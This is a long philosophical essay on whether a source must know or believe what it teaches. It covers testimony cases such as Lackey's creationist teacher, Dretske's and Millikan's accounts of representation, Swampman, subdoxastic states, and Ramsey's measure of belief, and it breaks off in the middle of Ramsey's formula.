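If people could learn a fact only from a source that knew it, "it taught me that p" would entail "it knows that p". As a claim about sources of every kind, this is false, since walkers learn from tracks and readers learn from dictionaries. But many philosophers have defended a narrower principle about testimony, a word they use for anything one person tells another, not just for what witnesses say in court. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives a version of it that applies to any speaker A and hearer B:

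B knows that p on the basis of A's testimony that p only if A knows that p.

Some philosophers argue that a hearer cannot get knowledge from a speaker who never had it. Graham and Bachman (2019), in *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission*, explain the view's appeal by comparing the hearer with a customer who cannot pay a bar tab. A friend with money can help, but a friend who is just as broke cannot. Defenders also compare testimony with memory, because nobody can know something today by remembering it unless they knew it before.

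If this principle is true, the dictionary and the track show only that the step from "taught me" to "knows" fails for things that merely let us find something out. The step would still hold for anything that tells us something, so a critic would have to show that the source in question doesn't really tell anyone anything.

### Informants and mere sources of information

Craig drew a distinction of this kind in *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), between informants, who tell us things, and mere sources of information, from which we work things out for ourselves. The same person can be either. A patient who says that her arm has gone numb is an informant about her arm. If the doctor gathers from her slurred speech that she has had a stroke, she is a source of information about the stroke, whether or not she knows she has had one. A track in the snow can only be a source. A dictionary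 is harder to classify because, even if the book itself tells nobody anything, the lexicographers arguably tell readers things through it, as people do through letters.

Craig associates the concept of knowledge with informants. He reached this view by asking what people use the concept for. People need true beliefs to act successfully, so they need sources that supply them. According to *Epistemic Analysis and the Possibility of Good Informants* (2004), Craig holds that the concept of knowledge serves "to flag approved sources of information".

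Finding a good informant is difficult because the inquirer does not yet know the answer. Someone lost in a strange city cannot check directions against the truth, as an examiner can check a candidate's answers. According to Craig, the inquirer needs to look for a property that she can detect without knowing the answer and that correlates with being right. Being a taxi driver is such a property if she wants directions. If she wants to know where someone was born, that person's willingness to answer is usually enough.

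This explains why people would want a word for good informants, but a good railway timetable is worth flagging too. Craig withholds "knows" from the timetable because he regards anyone or anything that lacks the relevant belief as a mere source of information. That fits ordinary speech, in which we call a timetable accurate but say that a stationmaster knows the times. However, people's need for true beliefs doesn't by itself explain this distinction, so Craig's account needs some further reason for it.

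Walker (2015), in *Enquiry and the Value of Knowledge*, raises a different difficulty. Craig assumes that inquirers want true beliefs, but perhaps they want knowledge. If they do, and the principle about testimony is correct, only people who know about a matter can be good informants about it. We would then have to settle what knowledge requires before we could say who the good informants are, so Craig's method could not tell us what knowledge requires.

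### A machine that knows without believing

Craig borrowed the contrast between inquirers and examiners from Bernard Williams, who used it to support nearly the opposite conclusion. In "Deciding to Believe" (1973), Williams imagined a machine that gathers information and prints statements. According to *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), a Harvard University course handout on the essay, the machine comes close to having beliefs because it has internal states that can be true or false, expresses them in statements, and can base them on evidence. But it has no will, so it cannot choose to state something insincerely. People can lie about their beliefs or keep them quiet, and Williams thought that being able to do so was part of what makes a state a belief.

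Williams would not credit the machine with even a rudimentary kind of belief, but he would credit it with a rudimentary kind of knowledge. He argued that when we want to learn something from others, we ask who knows the answer, and we are looking for a reliable source. "In this sense," he wrote, "the machine could certainly know something." He suspected that philosophers had come to think of knowledge as belief with additions because they kept imagining themselves as examiners, who already have the answer and ask whether someone else knows it or merely believes it.

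If Williams is right, the argument from correct answers to belief fails at its third step, the claim that whatever knows something believes it. The machine's user could say that the machine taught her something and knows what it taught her, but not that the machine believes it.

Walker objects that Williams has confused knowing something with being a reliable source of information about it. A book can be a reliable source, but it cannot literally know anything. Walker also doubts the diagnosis about examiners. If the examiner's question is about someone who has *asserted* that p, philosophers have seldom concentrated on it, since their examples rarely mention assertions. If it is about someone who truly *believes* that p, philosophers concentrate on it because they already think that knowledge requires belief.

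The first objection matters more here. Williams may have meant "know" in a loose sense that requires only reliability. But the dictionary also knows things in that sense, so having such knowledge is no evidence of a mind.

### The creationist teacher

A defender of the principle about testimony can say that Williams's machine doesn't testify, because it is not a person. Jennifer Lackey has argued that the principle fails even for human speakers.

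Some apparent counterexamples are easy to dismiss. Carter and Nickel, in *On Testimony and Transmission*, describe a man with laryngitis who has his eight-year-old son phone the internet provider. The boy repeats the instructions without understanding them, and the father fixes the router. The father has learned something from a speaker who did not know it, but defenders of the principle can reply that the boy was not testifying, only passing on someone else's words, much as an answering machine does.

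Lackey's teacher, Stella, understands what she says. She is a devout Christian who believes in creationism on faith and rejects evolution, though she accepts that the scientific evidence overwhelmingly favors it. She thinks that a teacher should present what the evidence best supports, so she consults reliable books, prepares reliable notes and tells her fourth-grade class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The pupils never hear about her own views, and they believe her. The argument against the principle has four premises:

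1. Stella does not believe that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*.
2. Nobody knows what they do not believe, so Stella does not know this.
3. Her pupils come to know it.
4. They know it on the basis of her testimony.

The first premise is part of the story. The second is the orthodox view, but someone who agreed with Williams could reject it and say that Stella knows how humans evolved, even though her faith keeps her from believing it. This would save the principle, but it would not let us infer belief from teaching. If the pupils learn from Stella, she has taught them something she does not believe, whether or not she knows it.

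Robert Audi challenges the last two premises together. If the pupils rely only on their teacher's word, they do not know, because she would teach whatever the school required, true or false, and they could easily have ended up with a false belief. If they also have reason to think that teachers at this school teach only truths, they may know, but not by testimony alone.

The first half of this dilemma works against an early version of the case, in which a Catholic school requires its staff to teach evolution. It works less well against the later version, because Stella follows the evidence and would not teach just anything. The second half is too strong, as Peter Graham has pointed out, because it implies that hardly anyone gains knowledge by testimony in a classroom.

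Elizabeth Fricker and Paul Faulkner have another reason for denying that the pupils know. They think that taking a speaker's word for something involves believing that the speaker knows it. Stella's pupils would then be relying on a false belief about her, much as Gettier's Smith relied on the false belief that Jones would get the job. But people sometimes gain knowledge from a false belief. A host who counts 31 guests when there are 30 still knows that 40 chairs will be enough.

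Other critics accept that the pupils know but deny that they know by testimony. People can learn to predict the weather from the behavior of animals, and a hearer can likewise treat a speaker's words as a sign that happens to correlate with the facts. This kind of knowledge does not require the speaker to know anything, and the principle was never meant to cover it.

Graham and Bachman report a good answer to this. It compares Stella's class with an imagined class whose teacher does believe in evolution, but whose pupils think and take in the lesson exactly as Stella's do. Those pupils rely on their teacher's word in the ordinary way. Since the classes differ only in what their teachers believe, Stella's pupils must rely on her word in the same way.

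A defender can still define "testimonial knowledge" as knowledge that a speaker had and passed on. Lackey asks why we should categorize the two classes' knowledge differently if one account can explain both. Even with this definition, we cannot infer "she knows" from "she taught me", because Stella's pupils can truly say that she taught them, whatever we call their knowledge.

Sebastian Kletzl reinterprets what Stella says. A lecturer on Plato's *Parmenides* may state one of its claims without adding "Plato says", and everyone understands that she is reporting the dialogue. Stella may likewise mean that, according to biologists, humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and she believes and knows that biologists say this. Carter and Nickel reply that pupils in a science class take the teacher to be describing the world, and that Stella is aware of this and does nothing to correct them. Her own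 attitude to the subject may resemble the Plato lecturer's, but she still tells the class that humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, not just that biologists say so.

### Does someone further back have to know?

Faulkner accepts that the pupils learn from a teacher who does not know, but he thinks their knowledge comes from earlier sources. Stella read books by people who knew how humans evolved, and she passed on what they knew. On this view, the principle needs only a small change, to require that some speaker in the chain, not necessarily the last, knows that p. The account also looks natural for the dictionary, since a definer knew what "vixen" means before any reader looked it up.

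Graham devised a case in which no earlier speaker has the knowledge. Mr. Jones is a creationist whose school requires him to teach evolution, and he has studied fossils thoroughly. On a field trip he finds a fossil, correctly works out what the theory implies about it, and tells the children that this extinct creature lived there millions of years ago. He does not believe this, partly because he does not think the earth is that old. If the children come to know that the creature lived there, they are the first to know it.

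Carter and Nickel wanted a case in which practicing scientists make the discovery, so they imagined three physicists whose religion requires them to deny that a certain particle exists. One of them unexpectedly observes the particle and submits a paper to *Nature*. The journal sends the paper to the other two, who repeat the experiment and get the same result. None of the three believes the result, and neither does Stella, who teaches it in a high-school physics class. Her pupils seem to learn that the particle exists from a chain of people who all disbelieve it.

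The story is far-fetched, but a principle about every speaker and hearer has to cover far-fetched cases too. Other readers of the journal would presumably believe the result, but the pupils did not get their knowledge from those readers.

Tyler Burge responds that in cases like these the chain as a whole has the knowledge, even if no single member does. He notes that mathematicians sometimes know a result collectively although none of them has full command of the proof. This is plausible for the fossil, because other people know what such fossils show and Mr. Jones knows what he has found. But Carter and Nickel worry that Burge's reply is dogmatic unless there is an independent reason to say that the knowledge must already have been in the chain. Some scientific instruments display their readings as ordinary sentences, and people gain knowledge from them without anyone insisting that the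 instruments know what they display. Carter and Nickel ask why human testimony should be different.

### Speakers and fuel gauges

Lackey's explanation of testimony leaves room for such a comparison. She holds that hearers learn from a speaker's words, which must be reliable even if the speaker's beliefs are not. Her most extreme example is Bertha, who after brain damage and a surgeon's secret intervention nearly always mistakes deer for horses and nearly always lies by calling these "horses" deer. She does the same with other animals. The mistake and the lie cancel out, like two faults in a meter, so her reports are reliable. When Bertha tells Henry that she saw a deer, she is lying, but what she says is true. Lackey thinks that Henry comes to know it.

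Graham (2000), in *Transferring Knowledge*, connects testimony with the sort of information that tracks carry. Graham holds that a hearer learns that p only if the hearer's state of understanding the speaker carries the information that p. The speaker's knowledge that p does not guarantee this.

Graham adapts a case of Dretske's about George, who can always tell a Médoc from a Chianti by taste but thinks that both come from Bordeaux. George drinks a Médoc, knows that it is a Bordeaux, and tells his friend Michael so. But he would have said the same about a Chianti, so Michael learns at most that the wine was either a Bordeaux or a Chianti. This is the reverse of Stella's case, in which she passes on knowledge that she does not have herself.

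Graham argues that a speaker's statements can carry information as a track does, even though a speaker can choose to lie. He reasons that when we ask what a track shows, we hold the circumstances fixed, and that a speaker's character is among the circumstances of a conversation. An honest person would not say that she had waffles for breakfast unless she believed it. If this is right, people could learn from the statements of Williams's machine even though it lacks a will. The lack of a will may still matter to whether the machine has beliefs.

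Ernest Sosa argues that learning from a speaker and learning from an instrument are alike in the most important way, because in both cases the learner's justification depends on the reliability of the source. A driver can learn from a fuel gauge that the tank is a quarter full if the needle would not easily point to a quarter when the tank held some other amount. She has to know how to read the dial, as a hearer has to understand the language, but she does not need to know how the gauge works. If the needle is stuck at a quarter, she cannot learn the fuel level from it, even when it happens to be right.

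Some attitudes, such as feeling betrayed, make sense toward speakers but not toward gauges. A driver who runs out of fuel because a friend lied about the tank can feel betrayed by the friend. If a faulty gauge misled her instead, she might curse it, but it would not have betrayed her. Some philosophers conclude that testimony justifies belief in its own way. On their "assurance view", a speaker who tells someone that p invites that person's trust and vouches for p. An assurance has to be given intentionally, unlike a fingerprint, which is evidence even if it was left by accident.

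Lackey replies with a case in which a friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open and Evelyn eavesdrops. The friend has assured only you. But if you and Evelyn are equally good judges of what people say and know the same things about the friend, her belief seems as well founded as yours. The assurance may well explain why you, and not Evelyn, could complain if the shop turned out to be closed, but it does not seem to explain how either of you knows that it is open.

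There is therefore a strong case for treating speakers and instruments alike as far as the learner's knowledge is concerned. "It taught me that p" means that the learner came to know p with the source's help. The source need not know p, even if it is a person. We can usually assume that teachers know what they teach, but we assume this because of other things we know about teachers.

Chatbots have revived the dispute over the comparison, because they answer questions in sentences but may have no more of a mind than a gauge. On a common view only people can testify, so a user who learns something from a chatbot is in effect reading an instrument, though one whose reliability can vary with the topic and the wording of the question. If Cappelen and Dever are right that ChatGPT performs speech acts, however, it can presumably tell people things. On the assurance view, the chatbot would also have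 to intend that its users trust it and that they recognize it is inviting their trust. But whether users are receiving testimony or reading an instrument would not settle whether the chatbot knows what they learn from it. Stella testifies without knowing, and the patient with slurred speech may know that she has had a stroke, even though the doctor works it out from the sound of her voice.

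## Information that a system uses for itself

A fuel gauge gives a driver information about the tank, but the gauge itself does not use it. Dretske (1986), in *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, similarly denied that computers deal with numerical information in the true sense, because symbols count as information only if they matter to whatever is manipulating them. This is a stricter use of the word than his earlier one, on which a print in the snow carries information whether or not it matters to anything. But it points to a difference between carrying information and having it. A system has the information that p only if the information affects what the system itself does, and does so because it is information about p.

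### What an onlooker can decode

Brains plainly use information, but an onlooker can also find information in a brain that the brain does not use. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, explain how this happens with a popular way of analyzing brain scans. In a simple experiment of this kind, volunteers in a scanner look many times at two sets of stripes that slope in different directions. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and records a signal from each that reflects the activity of the neurons there. A program called a linear classifier then calculates a weighted sum of the signals:

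w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ is the signal from the first voxel, w₁ is the weight the program gives it, and n is the number of voxels. The program uses some of the trials to adjust the weights until the sum is usually above a threshold for one set of stripes and below it for the other. Researchers then test the program on the remaining trials. If it does better than chance, the scans contain information about which stripes the person saw.

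Many neuroscientists go further and treat successful decoding as strong evidence that the brain activity *represents* what they decoded. Ritchie and colleagues call this inference the "decoder's dictum". By "representation" they roughly mean a state that carries information and plays a role in the brain because of that information. The inference is unreliable because a classifier will use any difference between the trials, whether or not the brain does. It looks reasonable because neurons probably combine the signals they receive in something like a weighted sum, so a linear classifier might stand in for the rest of the brain.

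Neuroscientists already know how V1, an early visual area, represents the slope of the stripes. Cells that respond to the same slope sit together in narrow columns. Voxels are usually too coarse to separate these columns, so the classifier must be relying on something else, such as slight irregularities in how the voxels sample the columns, or the way the edges of the picture affect V1. Researchers disagree about which. So even where the brain does represent what researchers have decoded, the classifier may not be using the signals that the brain uses.

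Better decoding doesn't solve the problem. In one study, a classifier identified visual motion with 86 percent accuracy from V1 but only 65 percent from V5/MT+, the region that specializes in motion. Decoding can also miss information that is there. In macaques, decoding from scans of certain regions did not reveal which face the animal was looking at, though single-cell recordings show that those regions strongly represent face identity. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation that decoded the binary representations of numbers from features of their decimal forms. Although binary and decimal are different systems, the one-to-one correspondence between their numbers was enough for the decoding to work.

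Researchers can look for the information a brain uses by comparing decoding with behavior. In another experiment, volunteers told shapes apart. A classifier could recover the shape's category from two parts of the visual system, but only one part showed a link between the classifier's success and whether the volunteer had answered correctly. This suggests that only the information in that part affected the answers. Ritchie and colleagues consider such evidence helpful but insufficient, because a region's information may merely accompany what the brain uses, or other regions may have to convert it into another form first. They want a psychologically plausible model that predicts behavior from the structure of the brain activity. For example, two studies found that people categorized a picture faster when their brain's response to it lay farther from the boundary between the categories.

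A researcher who relies only on a classifier is like the walker in the snowy field. Both have found information they can use, but this doesn't show whether its source uses it too.

### Learning gives a state a function

A state can carry information and cause behavior without that information explaining the behavior. In his 1985 lecture *Machines and the Mental*, Dretske described a police dog that has learned to wag its tail when it smells marijuana in luggage. A state of the dog's brain occurs when marijuana is near and makes the tail wag. An officer who sees the wagging comes to believe that the bag contains marijuana, but Dretske denied that the dog believes this. The dog's brain state means, in Grice's natural sense, that marijuana is present, yet Dretske thought that this meaning does not explain the wagging. He claimed that when he himself smells marijuana and wags a finger, the meaning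 of his inner state does explain what he does.

He used a doorbell to show how a meaning could have such an effect. A ring means that someone is at the door because the two regularly occur together, and people who have been exposed to this connection respond to the ring differently from people who have not.

Beckermann, in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen*, objects that a dog would pass this test. He imagines a dog called Hasso whose owner rings a bell whenever there is a full bowl in the kitchen. Hasso learns more than a fixed movement in response to the bell. If the door is shut, he may jump out of the window and come back in through the garden, or whine at his owner, and if he isn't hungry he stays on the sofa. Beckermann also argues that Hasso acts on what he has learned to associate with the sound, not on what the bell actually means. If the owner starts ringing it only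 when it rains, Hasso will still run to the kitchen.

Dretske's book *Explaining Behavior* (1988) goes some way toward meeting both points. It allows that trained animals have at least simple beliefs, and it traces the influence of meaning to the time when the animal was learning. His main example, which Lockery and Stich (1989) discuss in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, is a rat in a box with a light and a lever. Pressing the lever produces food, but only when the light is on. Dretske's account of what happens has four steps:

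1. When the light is on, the rat's brain is in some state C. C indicates that the light is on, but at first it has no effect on what the rat does with the lever.
2. The rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, and gets food. After this has happened a number of times, C begins to cause lever pressing.
3. C gains this control because it indicates that the light is on. If the food had not depended on the light, learning would not have connected C with the lever.
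4. C thereby acquires the function of indicating that the light is on. In Dretske's terms, it now *represents* the light as being on.

Suppose an experimenter later stimulates the rat's brain so that C occurs in the dark, and the rat presses the lever. C does not indicate that the light is on, because the light is off. But C still has the function of indicating this, as a broken clock still has the function of telling the time, so it misrepresents the light as being on. Before the training, a stray occurrence of C would not have been a mistake. Dretske cared about error because he thought that only a system that can get things wrong has anything like meaning when it gets them right. Egan quotes him on this in *How to Think about Mental Content*.

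The light, acting through C, made the rat press the lever just now. Dretske calls this a triggering cause. C leads to pressing rather than scratching because of what C indicated during the training, which Dretske calls a structuring cause. A full description of the rat's brain would not reveal the structuring cause. It might show that C is connected to pressing in this rat but not in its identical twin, but that difference comes from what happened to each rat.

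Real nervous systems do something like this. The sea slug *Aplysia* pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout, and a shock to its tail makes it pull much harder. If experimenters pair the activity of one sensory neuron in the siphon with shocks to the tail, that neuron's connection to the motor neurons grows stronger, but the connection from a siphon neuron whose activity they did not pair with shocks does not. The shocks come whatever the slug does, whereas the rat has to press a lever for its food. But Lockery and Stich point out that in both animals, the state that gains control is the one that indicated the relevant event.

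### What does the rat's state represent?

C indicates much more than the light. In the version of the experiment in Stich's *Building Belief* (1990), the experimenter closes one switch to turn on the light and another to connect the lever to the food dispenser. C therefore indicates that both switches are closed, that the experimenter is in the lab, that the city's power grid is working, and that pressing the lever will produce food. Stich agrees that C does not have the function of indicating the state of the power grid. But he sees no way to decide whether its function is to indicate the light or the food, and Dretske never defines "function" precisely enough to settle it.

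Dretske's rule is that C represents whichever fact explains why learning gave C control of the movement. Lockery and Stich apply this rule to another of his examples. A bird that eats a foul-tasting monarch butterfly soon learns to avoid monarchs, and it also avoids viceroys, which look like monarchs but taste fine. By Dretske's rule, the state that makes the bird avoid these butterflies represents only the foul-tasting monarchs, because only their taste led it to learn this. But suppose a rat gets food only some of the times it presses the lever when the light flashes. By the same rule, C would represent only the flashes that were followed by food, although the rat has surely learned about the light in general. If a state instead represents everything that triggers it, the bird is not mistaken about viceroys, and it is hard to see how it could ever be mistaken.

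People's beliefs are much more specific than this. Oedipus believed that Jocasta would be a good person to marry, but he did not believe that his mother would be. Lockery and Stich conclude that Dretske's account helps explain animal behavior but is a poor model of human belief. That seems fair, but the rat can still use information for itself even if nobody can say exactly what C represents, because the connection between the light and the food changed what the rat does without an onlooker having to interpret C.

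A harder problem for Dretske is that learning tolerates error. If C had sometimes occurred in the dark during training, it would not have indicated the light in his strict sense, but the rat might well have learned to press the lever anyway. When false alarms do little harm, a state that causes many of them can even be more useful than a more accurate one that misses some real cases. In such cases, we can't explain C's control over the lever by saying that C indicated the light. Dretske could require only that the light was more likely to be on when C occurred, but he would have to explain why C's function is to occur only when the light is on, and not just to be right often enough for the rat to get fed.

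Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, argues that C's function of indicating the light cannot explain why C causes pressing, because C acquires that function only once it already causes pressing. C causes pressing because it *used to* indicate the light. Dretske's defenders can reply that mentioning what C represents is an indirect way of referring to this earlier fact, but Ludwig asks why we don't just mention the earlier fact. This is a serious objection to Dretske's larger project, which was to show that what people believe helps to explain what they do. It does less damage to his distinction between the rat and a track, because the earlier fact is about the rat's own history, and nothing similar has happened to the snow.

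### Consumers inside the organism

Ruth Millikan's account belongs to the same family as Dretske's, but she focuses on a state's effects rather than its causes. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) explains the idea using the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. The monkey that calls is the "producer", and a monkey that responds is the "consumer". The consumer's behavior determines what the call represents. If the monkeys respond by taking cover from an attack from above, the call represents an eagle or something like it, because taking cover helps them survive when one is present.

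A producer and a consumer can also be parts of one organism. Dretske had written about bacteria that contain magnetosomes, tiny magnets that line up with the earth's magnetic field. Oxygen is toxic to these bacteria, and water near the surface contains a lot of it. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downward toward the north, so a bacterium that swims in the direction of its magnets moves away from the oxygen. The magnets respond to magnetic north, but in Millikan's view they represent water without oxygen. In a passage that the blog post *Ruth Millikan's Biosemantics* (2007) quotes, she tells us to concentrate on the systems that react to the magnets. North as such is no use to those systems, which need the magnets to point toward water without oxygen.

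If someone holds a bar magnet over the water, the bacterium may swim up into the oxygen and die. Its magnets still line up with the local field, but on Millikan's account they misrepresent where the safe water is.

The bacterium's parts have their functions because they helped its ancestors to survive, so the bacterium did not have to learn any of this. Polo Camacho and Symons (2021), in *Millikan's biological explanation of mental representation*, say that this reliance on evolutionary history distinguishes Millikan's account from most others. Millikan, in *A Bet With Peacocke*, insists that something entirely new in one individual can still have a function that evolution explains. This leaves room for new thoughts, such as a thought about a fridge, which nobody's ancestors had any use for. A chameleon, for example, may turn a shade that no chameleon has been before, and the shade still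 has the function of matching what the animal is sitting on.

Her account handles unreliable signs better than Dretske's does. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. The slap can represent danger even if most slaps are false alarms, because diving helps only when there is danger. On her account, the rat's C would represent that pressing the lever produces food, not that the light is on, because pressing helps the rat only if it produces food.

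But moving attention away from what causes a state creates a problem for Millikan. Biologists may say that a bacterium survived because its magnets correctly represented where the safe water was. If "correctly" means only that conditions would make swimming that way succeed, this comes close to saying that the bacterium succeeded because conditions were right for success. Nicholas Shea (2007), in *Consumers Need Information*, therefore adds a requirement about the input. A state must carry information about what it represents and have a consumer that needs that information. This seems right, and it brings the account closer to Dretske's.

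Few people would say that the bacterium believes anything about oxygen. According to *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, a set of lecture notes, the magnetosome is an example of what Millikan later called a "push-me pull-you" representation, which describes the world and directs action at the same time. The bacterium can't store the information for later or combine it with other information.

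### A creature with no history

Both accounts depend on the past, and some philosophers think this must be a mistake. The usual example is Swampman, whom Donald Davidson invented in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical copy of a living man. Swampman walks home, greets his neighbors and looks in the fridge for a beer, which he seems to believe is there. But he has learned nothing and has no ancestors, so none of his inner states has acquired a function. Dretske and Millikan therefore have to deny that he believes anything, at least at first. Ludwig similarly argues that we would readily explain the actions of someone who came into existence five minutes ago by citing that person's reasons, despite the lack of earlier learning.

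Some people who find this example persuasive do not claim that Swampman has all the original man's thoughts. Joe Levine's work suggests that Swampman might have the concept of a watery substance even if he lacked the concept of water, though *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* argues that this does not follow. Millikan and Papineau reply that their theory is about real organisms, just as a theory of water is about real water, and that it need not fit what people would say about an imaginary creature. Dretske can add that Swampman would begin to acquire beliefs as soon as he began to learn.

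These replies will not satisfy someone who is sure that Swampman wants a beer and thinks he can get one. But dropping the requirement of a history would not show that the track or the dictionary knows anything. Swampman seems to have beliefs because his inner states guide him to the kitchen and, if he finds the fridge empty, lead him to look elsewhere. Anyone convinced by the example should conclude that present use of information matters more than past learning or evolution, and neither a track nor a dictionary uses the information it carries.

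### No reader in the snow, and none in the book

A footprint affects the snow around it, for instance by collecting meltwater. But water would collect in any hollow of that shape, even a fake print made by a person, so the print's connection with a fox explains nothing that happens to the snow. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* explains that a sign is more than a natural sign only if it connects a sender with a receiver, and the two have evolved to work together. The print also fails this test, because foxes' feet did not evolve to signal where the fox has been. Scent marks are different, since foxes leave them for other foxes to smell. A lynx that has learned to follow fox tracks may have a brain state that represents a fox, but the track remains a natural sign.

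A dictionary comes closer, because lexicographers write its entries to inform readers, and readers use them. The entry for "vixen" therefore has a function, and the entry for "dord" failed to perform the same function when it misinformed people about physics. But a thing can have a function and be capable of error without having any information for itself. It also matters whose behavior the information guides. A bacterium's magnets guide the bacterium itself, and its survival depends on the result. The entry for "vixen" guides people who talk and write about foxes, and the dictionary is neither helped nor harmed by the entry's being true.

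Dretske's essay "If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works", quoted at length in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Robot Intentionality III*, gives a reason to doubt that a dictionary could have information because its readers use it. Dretske compares an explanation of thought to a recipe. Someone can make candy out of candy, but a recipe that lists candy as an ingredient does not explain what candy is. Similarly, we can't explain how something comes to think by pointing out that people interpret it, because interpreting is already thinking. A dictionary's reader could think before she opened it, so her use of it does not explain how the dictionary itself could think.

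## What makes a state a belief

A system can use information for itself without believing it, as human vision often does. Because our eyes are a few centimeters apart, each gets a slightly different image of a nearby object. The brain measures this difference, called binocular disparity, and uses it to judge distance. The psychologist Béla Julesz showed that disparity alone is enough to make people see depth. He gave each eye a copy of the same random pattern of black and white dots, which contained no other clue to distance. When the copies were identical, the pattern looked flat. When he shifted a patch of dots sideways in one copy, people saw the patch in front of the other dots or behind them, depending on the direction of the shift.

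Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, points out that the people in this experiment believe that some dots look nearer than others, but cannot say why. Some state of their visual system presumably represents how far the patch has shifted, and their belief depends on that state, yet they have no belief about the shift itself. Stich calls such states "subdoxastic", meaning that they are among the immediate causes of beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. Another example is the information about grammar that lets English speakers recognize at once that a new sentence is ungrammatical. Their brains presumably store this information, but linguists have to work hard to discover the rules.

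The disparity state fits Dretske's and Millikan's standards for representation well, because it has the function of carrying this information and other parts of the visual system depend on it. So belief must require more than representation.

### Reasoning with a belief

Stich thinks we deny that these states are beliefs partly because we have no access to them. People can normally report a belief when asked, and they become aware of it when they attend to it. Nobody can do either with binocular disparity. The unconscious beliefs of psychoanalysis are only an apparent exception, because psychoanalysts suppose that some mechanism blocks access the person would otherwise have.

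A person's access to a state does not always settle whether it is a belief. E. H. Hess showed men two nearly identical photographs of a girl, one of them retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found her more attractive in the retouched photograph but generally could not say how the two differed. Some of them might have noticed the pupils if Hess had asked about them. Stich thinks the question would have caused a new belief, whereas asking someone for her mother's maiden name brings to mind a belief she already had.

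He explains the difference by how well a state connects with a person's other beliefs. Beliefs are "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help someone infer almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Suppose a woman comes to believe that if r is a rule of English grammar, then the linguist Noam Chomsky is badly mistaken. If she also believes that r is a rule, she will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. If her brain merely stores r as part of her ability to speak English, she will not draw that conclusion. Beliefs also have little effect on such isolated states. A trustworthy person or an instrument could convince her that a dot's image had shifted on one retina, but that belief would not put her visual system into the state that represents such a shift.

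Gareth Evans made a similar point about action in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), arguing that a belief can serve many projects. Someone who believes that a liquid is poisonous may refuse to drink it, lock it away from children or slip it into an enemy's tea. A rat that has learned to avoid a food that made it sick uses what it has learned only to avoid that food.

A road sign, a navigation program and a driver each carry the information that a certain bridge is closed. The sign, at the turnoff, has the words "Bridge closed" on it. The program stores a map as a network of junctions and stretches of road, each stretch with a travel time, and finds the route with the shortest total time. When the highway authority reports the closure, the program removes the bridge from the network. The driver has heard about the closure on the radio.

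The words on the sign have no effect on anything else in the sign. The change to the program's map has many effects, because it can alter the route between any two places on opposite sides of the river, but they are all on routes and arrival times. The driver can also conclude that the café on the far bank will be quiet, that her brother will be late for work, and that a man who claims to have just driven across is lying. The program's entry is more widely useful than the state that represents disparity, but by Stich's standard it is still much closer to that state than to the driver's belief.

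Gilbert Harman rejected this way of drawing the line. He argued that perception is a kind of inference that starts with the stimulation of the retina, and that people in some sense believe whatever they use as premises. Stich accepts that perception may involve inference, but concludes that inference can involve states other than beliefs. He also asks Harman what people believe when light stimulates their retinas. Harman did not want to say that they believe something about their retinas, since most people know nothing about them, and he suggested that the content might be impossible to put into words. But we can easily say that the disparity state represents how far the patch has shifted, and it sounds wrong only when we say that the person believes this.

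Declan Smithies, in a blog post that shares its title with Stich's paper, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, imagines someone who is ready to judge that a principle of grammar is true, and who believes that if it is true then Chomsky is mistaken, but who is not disposed to infer that Chomsky is mistaken. It seems natural to say that this person believes the principle but fails to connect it with her other belief, as people often do. If so, a belief need not be so well integrated with a person's other beliefs that she draws every inference it should support. A person who could draw no conclusions from the principle would be harder to describe as believing it, because her judgment would be little more than recitation.

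Animals also give some reason to doubt a strict requirement. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, argues that an animal can have reasons for what it does even if it can use them only in one kind of situation, such as dealings with other members of its group. She calls these "islands of practical rationality". The animal must be able to make mistakes, and its reasons must hang together to some extent, but they need not be promiscuous. Hurley is writing about reasons for action, which leaves open whether the states behind them are beliefs. Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, holds that learning more about animals would not settle whether they have beliefs, because the dispute is over whether our concept of belief properly applies to them. If Hurley is right, the narrowness of the navigation program does not by itself show that it has no reasons for the routes it selects.

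### Revising a belief

Beliefs also respond to evidence. If the driver sees cars coming over the bridge, she will stop believing that it is closed. The sign will stay as it is until someone takes it down. The program is again between the driver and the sign. Some navigation programs track their users' phones, and such a program might restore the bridge to its map after several phones had crossed the river there. But it can correct its map only through the few channels its designers provided, whereas the driver could change her mind because of a newspaper, a neighbor's remark or the sound of trucks.

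People do not always meet this standard either. Visitors to a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon may tremble even though they are sure the glass will hold. The philosopher Tamar Gendler argued in 2008 that the state that makes them tremble is not a belief but an "alief", because it does not respond to their evidence. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* replies that the states behind what we say are less sensitive to evidence and less well integrated than such arguments assume, while the states behind our other behavior are more sensitive and better integrated. It concludes that both are about equally good candidates for belief. That may be right about the walkway, but it doesn't show that a road sign has beliefs, since a standard that everyone meets imperfectly can still exclude something that does not meet it at all.

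### Acting on a belief

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, compared a belief to a map that we steer by. In *Truth and Probability*, which he wrote in 1926, he proposed to measure how strongly people believe things by what they are prepared to do. He imagined a traveler who thinks he is on the right road but is not certain, and who sees someone across the fields whom he could ask. Let r be the value to the traveler of ending up in the right place, w the value of ending up in the wrong one, and f(d) the cost of walking a distance d to ask. If p is his degree of belief that he is on the right road, he can expect pr + (1 − p)w from carrying on and r − f(d) from asking. If d is the greatest distance he is willing to walk, these are equal, and so

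p = 1 − f(d)/(r − w)

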